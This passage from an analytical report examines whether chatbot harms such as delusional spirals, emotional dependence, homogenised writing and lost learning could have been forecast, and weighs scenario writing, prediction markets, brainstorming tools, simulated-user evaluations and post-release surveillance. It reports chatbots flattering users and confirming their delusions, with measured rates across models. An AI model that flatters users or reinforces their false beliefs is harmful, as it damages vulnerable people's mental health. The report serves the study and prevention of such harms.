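All three communities tended to overlook harm to satisfied users and harm that builds up gradually. None estimated how many people any of the five harms would affect. Other gaps were unique to one group.

The AI-risk community tended to treat present harms as clues to larger ones. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), for example, appeared on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book about human extinction from AI. It calls the harm to vulnerable people tragic, but discusses the cases because they show that chatbots feed delusions even though they can explain why this is wrong and their developers are trying to stop them. This is a reasonable use of the evidence. But people who study harms for what they reveal about future systems have little reason to look for harms that don't, which may be why the community missed homogenised writing and lost learning.

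The ethics community had the widest view of the three groups, with no "absent" in its column, but it lacked depth, as four of its five grades are only "listed". Both it and the sceptics expected harm mainly from a product's faults. The sceptics hardly considered what would happen if people found the models good company.

### Did companies ignore the warnings?

A competing explanation is that researchers foresaw these harms and companies ignored them. The row on emotional dependence supports this, since Barnes and Microsoft's team had both published warnings that companies could have acted on. Some users became dependent on chatbots anyway, so a better forecast might have made little difference.

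OpenAI's conduct in 2025 also gives this account some support. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that on 15 April, less than two weeks before the sycophantic update, the company removed "mass manipulation" from the framework it uses to assess risks before release. A check for mass manipulation might not have caught a model that flattered people one at a time, but it was a bad time to do less about persuasion.

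OpenAI made progress on sycophancy once it started measuring it. The company reported that, in tests designed to provoke sycophancy, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5% before. These tests may understate the problem because OpenAI ran them itself, and *If Anyone Builds It* points out that ChatGPT was still obsequious in August 2025. But such tests didn't depend on any discovery made in 2025, so a company that took the early warnings seriously could probably have developed one sooner.

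The claim that companies ignored warnings is less convincing for the other harms, because nobody had warned of them. No text in the table describes a user and an ordinary chatbot building a delusion together. The only material on homogenised writing is a remark about majority views and an experiment with picture captions. Companies can still fairly be blamed for not investigating further.

### Could anyone have ranked a rare harm?

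Some harms may be too rare for anyone to rank before a billion people use the product. Suppose that one user in 10,000 develops a delusional spiral each year, close to Alexander's looser estimate. A company that followed 1,000 testers for a year would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. It would need roughly 30,000 testers to raise that chance to 95%.

A trial would also have to distinguish delusional spirals from ordinary psychosis. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the share of people who have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives at about 3%. Spread evenly over 60 years, that is one person in 2,000 each year. A trial with 30,000 testers would therefore include about 15 people who became psychotic for other reasons and three in a delusional spiral, and some people might belong to both groups.

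The website argues that this background rate doesn't excuse the chatbot. It gives the example of a man called John who agrees that flattery can inflame psychosis, then tells his vulnerable friends that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. John behaves badly even if his friends would have fallen ill without him. This is a good argument about John's character, but it doesn't help estimate how many people he harms.

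Delusional spirals are so rare that nobody in 2021 could have given a reliable rate for them. But forecasters could have described the mechanism, because it depends on chatbots agreeing with their users, which is much more common than psychosis. Rarity doesn't excuse missing the other harms. Bastani and colleagues detected lost learning with about a thousand pupils, and Padmakumar and He needed only 38 writers to find that essays had become more alike.

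### Were the harms too small to matter?

Forecasters may also have been right to give these harms little weight. Chatbots' average effects on loneliness appear to be small, few healthy people seem to become psychotic from using them, and much of the homogenisation found so far is in style. Someone who believes AI could end civilisation can accept all the evidence since 2021 and still agree with Barnes's ranking.

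This is a good reason to rank a harm low, but a weaker reason to leave it out. It also doesn't apply to every row. Scoring 17% lower on an exam is a substantial loss for a pupil, and curl's maintainers are unlikely to consider their workload a minor problem. Forecasters also didn't apply this standard to disinformation, which they wrote about at length before anyone had shown that its effects would be large.

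Only Barnes can fairly use this defence, because she compared the size of the threat with that of other threats and gave her reasons. The others made no estimate, so even if the harms turn out to be small, they will have been right to say little only by luck.

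## Which forecasting practices would have caught these harms?

A fair test of a forecasting practice is whether it would have found these harms from what people knew in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Hindsight makes the test too easy to pass, because anyone who has read about Allan Brooks knows which story to write and which question to ask. A practice's record on other problems therefore matters as much as how well it fits this one.

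### A story about one user

In scenario writing, a forecaster describes the coming year in detail, then works out what would plausibly follow, year by year. Kokotajlo told Collier that this had led him to "a question that hadn't even been asked at the time", which was how chatbots would come to describe themselves. He thought of it only when his story reached the point where people could ask them. Writing out the steps can also change how likely an outcome seems, because the writer may find that a crazy-sounding idea needs only ordinary steps or that a plausible one has a gap they can't fill.

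Scenario writing could have caught delusional spirals in 2021 if the story had followed a single user. The chatbots in Kokotajlo's story already gave whatever answers users rewarded, and many people treated them as friends, but he mostly followed companies, governments and the chatbots themselves. He could have spent two pages on a man at home on sick leave who tells a chatbot each evening about his theory of gravity. He would then have had to decide what the chatbot says on the second evening and on the tenth, which nobody has to do when writing a list of risks. If the chatbot must always please the man, its praise has to grow, and before long he is writing to universities about his theory.

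The evidence for scenario writing is mostly this one essay's good record, which is weak support because the essay became well known partly for being right, and less successful scenarios attract less attention. Scenarios also inevitably produce false alarms. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has only an 11% chance of coming true. Apart from the propaganda, Kokotajlo expected companies to create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, and expected assistants to play video games with their users. He told Collier that he should have done more rough arithmetic on the video game idea, since processing the images is expensive and would bring in little revenue.

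### Questions that somebody has to ask

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities and the organisers score them afterwards. Either could have supplied the probabilities missing from the 2021 lists of harms. But people can't trade on a harm until somebody writes a question about it, and few people in 2021 would have thought to ask whether a chatbot would persuade a recruiter that he had broken the world's encryption.

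A forecasting question also needs an answer that everybody will accept. "Will chatbots cause delusions?" would fail, because even the professionals who knew Brooks's case disagreed about whether he was ill. "Will a coroner name a chatbot as a contributing cause of a death by 2025?" is easier to settle but covers only the most extreme cases. Barnes's companion bot would have made a good question, because she had defined it in testable terms. Organisers could also have asked how many users would try to stop and fail. A tournament might then have produced a numerical forecast of emotional dependence, though only because Barnes had already thought of it.

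The case for using markets and tournaments here rests on their record with subjects such as elections, and that record may not carry over to harms that take years to become visible. They would raise few false alarms in the strict sense, because a 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Kokotajlo encourages everybody to do this kind of forecasting and regards his stories as a complement to it. A story can supply the events to forecast, and people who didn't write it can then judge how likely each one is.

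### The last time people talked to machines

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will go. For a chatbot that people would talk to for months, the obvious cases in 2021 were ELIZA, XiaoIce and Replika. People confided in all three, though the programs differed greatly in ability. A forecaster who started with these cases would have expected users to become attached and some to become dependent, since Microsoft had already limited XiaoIce's sessions to protect people's health. Using this reference class would have caught emotional dependence more reliably than any other practice, but only part of the delusional spiral, because the false beliefs of ELIZA's and Replika's users were about the program itself.

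Other harms also had reference classes. The Stanford report suggested calculators as one for lost learning, and Arnold and colleagues had tested how phone keyboards affected writing. Email would have been a good reference class for the overloading of checkers, because it made messages almost effortless to send while reading them still took somebody's time.

False alarms come from choosing the wrong reference class, and there is seldom an agreed way to choose. Kokotajlo made this point to Collier about economic growth, where forecasters can extrapolate several past trends and have to argue about which is reasonable. A forecaster reasoning from social media would expect people to use chatbots more than they want to, but would also expect polarisation and waves of propaganda. Kokotajlo's own forecast of separate internets failed because he extrapolated the wrong trend. Comparing several classes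 helps show which patterns recur. People confided in all the chatbots, for example, but polarisation didn't appear across them.

Forecasters can also get a base rate from a reference class only if someone has counted how often the harm occurred. Microsoft reported how many people had used XiaoIce, but not how many had become dependent on it. A forecaster could have used that case to explain the harm, but not to estimate how likely it was.

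### Working through every cell

In their NeurIPS impact statements, researchers mostly named familiar risks such as privacy and bias. Structured brainstorming is meant to prevent this by making people consider cases they would otherwise skip.

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid to anticipate a product's harms. The rows are people the product might affect, and the columns are ways it might misbehave. For each cell, software writes the start of a short story ("imagine you are an applicant..."), and crowd workers and a language model complete it with a harm. In tests on five products, including software for hiring and for diagnosing disease, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 harms. The combined set was more varied than either source's alone. Nine specialists who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed.

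GPT-3 was available in 2021, so a team could have applied this method to a chatbot then. Whether it would have helped depends on which columns the team chose for its grid. Buçinca and colleagues studied products that give yes-or-no decisions, and their columns described errors, such as rejecting a good applicant. The invented grid below adds a column for a chatbot that makes no mistakes.

| Person | The chatbot gives a wrong answer | The chatbot does what users want, every day for a year |
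|---|---|---|
| A lonely user | Follows bad medical advice | Stops ringing his friends |
| A pupil | Hands in a false date | Can't write an essay alone |
| A volunteer who checks reports | Wastes an hour on an invented fault | Receives ten good reports a day |

The middle column contains harms that sceptics and ethics researchers had described by 2021. The last column contains most of the harms they missed, and adding that column requires no knowledge of later models.

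A second tool, *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), is meant to help developers consider harms while they write instructions for a language model. It reads the instructions and shows news reports of related incidents, along with possible users and harms generated by a model. The researchers first interviewed six developers without expertise in responsible AI, none of whom usually thought about harms while writing instructions.

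To test Farsight, the researchers first asked 42 people to list harms from an email summariser. Each person then used one of three aids on a different task, and finally listed harms from an article summariser without help. People who had used Farsight named 2.4 more harms than before, and those who had used a simpler version named 3.0 more. A written guide that combined existing advice made almost no difference. Some participants also said that they had at first thought about protecting the company, but had begun to think about the people using the product.

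The harms participants added were no more likely or severe, on average, than the earlier ones. The experts who judged this barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the tool makes lists longer, but there is no good evidence that it helps anyone choose from them. Participants also did their last task in the same session, so it is unclear whether the habit lasted beyond it.

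Group workshops are an older method. In a futures wheel, people write a development in the middle of a sheet, ask what would happen next, and add rings of consequences. If the development is "every pupil has a chatbot that writes essays", the first ring might be better homework, the second teachers who can't tell what their pupils know, and the third worse exam results. This exercise would have caught lost learning in 2021, and a teacher in the group would probably have reached the third ring quickly. An empathy map follows one person and records what they see, say, do, hear, think and feel, so it is better for predicting dependence.

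Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested AI help with both methods in ten workshops with 54 people. AI help improved the assessment of a companion chatbot but brought little improvement for software that allocates donated kidneys, where specialist knowledge matters more. Companion chatbots had been in the news for years by the time of the study, so the AI could repeat known harms. A team in 2021 would not have had that help. The same limit applies to tools that retrieve past incidents, including several that *RiskLens* (2026) describes.

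All these methods produce many false alarms. AHA! generated over 800 harms for each product, and reading them at one minute each would take a reviewer about 14 hours. The specialists warned Buçinca and colleagues that the tool might replace the difficulty of thinking up harms with the demanding job of reviewing them. Curl's maintainers have faced a similar burden in reviewing false bug reports.

### Conversations long enough to go wrong

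A developer can also run a product for a long time before releasing it and observe its effects. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) lists five ways to measure influence on people, roughly in order of cost: tests of whether a model refuses improper requests, automated conversations with a simulated user, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, analysis of real chat logs, and randomised trials with people. Researchers mostly use the first two because they can repeat them often, but only data from real people can show how a conversation changes a person.

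A 2021 trial like Kirk and colleagues', but with Replika instead of a specially adjusted model, could have detected growing attachment. It would have needed to run long enough, since the later three-week trial of Replika found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. For other harms, a trial in 2021 might have given false reassurance. Padmakumar and He found no significant homogenisation with the original GPT-3, and pupils would have had little reason to let a model that was bad at arithmetic do their maths. Because a trial tests only the existing product, developers would have had to repeat it for each important new model.

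Simulated users make it practical to repeat tests. *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* (Clegg, 2025) describes an early test, psychosis-bench, that takes models through 16 invented conversations in which a delusion develops. Every model failed to some extent, often by not challenging the belief, and did worse when the signs were subtle.

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 real cases covering addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They varied the user's age, sex and income to get 2,160 scenarios, and had four models respond as the simulated person got worse. A fifth model judged that 37% of the replies it rated made further harm more likely. But the judge saw each exchange without the earlier conversation, so it could easily miss replies that were harmful only because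 they repeated many similar ones.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 extracts, mostly about 20 messages long, from the real chats of 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm. After each user message, it gave the model the exact conversation so far and scored its reply for 16 kinds of behaviour. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same chat raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A developer who tests only short conversations will therefore underestimate the problem.

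The comparison between models shows what such a test might have caught before a release.

| Source of the replies | Share of replies with delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

GPT-4o did clearly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. If OpenAI had run a test like this before May 2024, it would have had a reason to delay GPT-4o. The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the gap, because GPT-4o had written most of the earlier replies in the extracts and may continue its own style more readily. Part of the apparent improvement in GPT-5.4 also comes from how the researchers chose the extracts. They picked ones where things went wrong, so even running GPT-4o again gave far fewer delusional replies than the original conversations, which came mostly from the same model.

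DelusionEval can't show whether a more sceptical chatbot would have stopped the spiral early, because the tested model's replies don't affect what the user says next. It also needs transcripts from people who have already come to harm. In 2021 a team would have had to invent the user, perhaps from Replika users' posts, and the models of the time were poor at long conversations. The practice would have helped much more in 2023. It would also have raised false alarms about novelists whose characters believe strange things, since a program that scores replies can mistake fiction for delusion.

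### Six million years of use

Testing a chatbot's replies can show that it encourages delusions, but not how many people become ill. A forecaster in 2021 could have worked out how hard that number would be to find. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies from many countries and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. This is lower than the one in 2,000 used earlier because that figure measures psychotic episodes, while this one counts first diagnoses of a disorder in adults aged 18 to 64.

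If a billion adults used a chatbot and it had no effect on their mental health, about 270,000 would still have a first episode of psychosis each year. Many would have talked to the chatbot shortly beforehand, and some would have told it about their delusions. A forecaster could therefore have predicted newspaper stories about chatbots and psychosis whether or not chatbots caused any of the episodes.

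Now suppose that the chatbot raises the rate by 5%. That means about 13,000 more people each year, which would be a serious harm. To detect it, researchers have to tell the rise apart from chance. If they expect *N* cases, the actual number will typically differ from *N* by about √*N*. A rise of *r* adds *rN* cases, and a common standard for a signal is twice the chance variation:

*rN* = 2√*N*, so *N* = 4/*r*²

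For a rise of 5%, *r* is 0.05 and *N* is 1,600. At 26.6 cases per 100,000 people a year, the researchers must follow six million people for a year.

| True rise in the rate | Expected cases needed | People to follow for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,600 | 6 million |
| 10% | 400 | 1.5 million |
| 20% | 100 | 376,000 |
| 50% | 16 | 60,000 |

Alexander's strict estimate of one new case of full psychosis per 100,000 people a year would be a rise of about 4%, so the first row is the realistic one. No company could run such a trial before release. Even with six million people, a true 5% rise would meet the standard only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 12 million.

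The calculation also assumes that researchers know the normal rate exactly, but the pooled figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22.0 to 31.7, and rates differ greatly between places and methods of counting. They also change over time. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* reports that the rate in one part of south-east London rose 28% in about ten years, from 49.4 to 63.1 per 100,000. The later count ended in 2012, before any chatbot of this kind existed. Researchers who compared the years before and after ChatGPT could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the chatbot. Comparing similar people who do and don't use it would be better, but this would require about 12 million people in each group, and heavy users may differ from everyone else in ways that affect their risk.

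Forecasters can identify the mechanism of a harm, its likely victims, and the behaviour a developer should test. They can also estimate in advance how much evidence a claim about the harm's frequency will need. Only monitoring after release can establish the actual rate of a rare harm. A billion users accumulate six million years of use in a little over two days, so the difficulty is linking the company's records of who uses the chatbot to hospitals' records of who falls ill.

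### Side effects of a conversation

Medicine has a similar problem, because a trial with a few thousand patients will miss a rare side effect. Regulators therefore collect reports after a drug goes on sale and investigate when a pattern appears. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme for reporting suspected side effects of medicines to cover mental health harms from AI, and argues that regulators should make such surveillance compulsory.

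Collecting users' complaints can reveal harms that nobody foresaw. If Replika's makers had been obliged to collect and publish complaints in 2021, users who felt guilty about leaving their chatbot alone could have reported it in their own words. Delusional spirals are harder to catch this way, because a person in one may think something wonderful is happening. Brooks would have had nothing to report until he got a reply from Gemini that his theory was almost certainly false. *An Echo Chamber of One* sensibly recommends that developers take reports from families as well.

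*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a first attempt to study such reports, analyses 185 accounts that affected people and their relatives submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. The accounts often described delusions, intensive use and a chatbot that seemed to confirm those beliefs. Because nobody verified the accounts and people chose to send them, the researchers treat them as a preliminary signal and draw no conclusion about cause or frequency. In their study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues also asked companies to share anonymised data on borderline cases, where somebody used a chatbot in a worrying way but reported no harm. Those cases would help researchers find out who recovers and why.

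News reports are a poorer source. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search of the OECD's incident monitor for American cases resembling reported harms from chatbots, including suicide and self-harm. The search found eight cases in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Eight might have been enough to start an investigation, but the researchers searched with descriptions based partly on later events, so someone reading the monitor in 2024 might not have seen a pattern. Much of the increase may also have occurred because journalists had learned to ask about chatbots.

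Any reporting scheme will produce false alarms, because of the 270,000 people who would become ill anyway. It also won't catch homogenised writing or lost learning. Detecting homogenised writing requires regular measurement of large collections of text, and detecting lost learning requires exams taken without a chatbot.

### Who was watching in 2026?

OpenAI already had a team investigating how people used ChatGPT when Brooks began his conversation. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search for signs of psychological distress. OpenAI's monitoring, like its release tests, therefore focused on bad actors. One of the first signs came instead from users who emailed Sam Altman and other executives in March 2025 about their incredible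 conversations with ChatGPT (The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025)).

Companies now test for these harms much more. In September 2026, OpenAI published a test that it had developed with more than 80 mental health professionals (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). The test covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies, and it is open, so outsiders can run it on any company's models. Reviewing real conversations is going less well. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the messages it has to examine. Safeguards can also fail at the last step. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers evidence of such failures.

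Public bodies have done more research and review than monitoring. Britain's AI Security Institute runs large trials, including the month-long one by Kirk and colleagues. Govers and colleagues note that the European Commission uses a commercial planning tool with futures wheels and AI-generated risks, but they found no good evidence that the AI in such tools improves assessments. In the United States, a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, Congress's audit office, states that the Food and Drug Administration has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Experts warned GAO that some safeguards may not work and that others may not keep up with the technology. A compulsory scheme like the Yellow Card was still a proposal in August 2026.

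So far there is no clear case of one of these practices identifying a new harm before users, doctors or journalists noticed it. Vanderbilt searched its medical records because clinicians had already seen more patients with delusions about AI, Psychiatric News reports. The simulated tests for delusions came after the first reported cases. Østergaard's 2023 editorial came early, but he used no formal method.

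Detecting a danger also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* describes a user whose conversations worried employees months before a shooting in which eight people died. That is a different harm. A company that reported every violent conversation to the police would also accuse many innocent people.

The nearest thing to an early warning about dependence was the study of heavy users that OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025. It gave safety researchers the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that some employees thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed. Their doubts were reasonable, since many participants had dropped out. But a reminder to take a break does little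 harm if the warning turns out to be false, so it needed much less proof than withdrawing a model would have. OpenAI returned to the idea months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.
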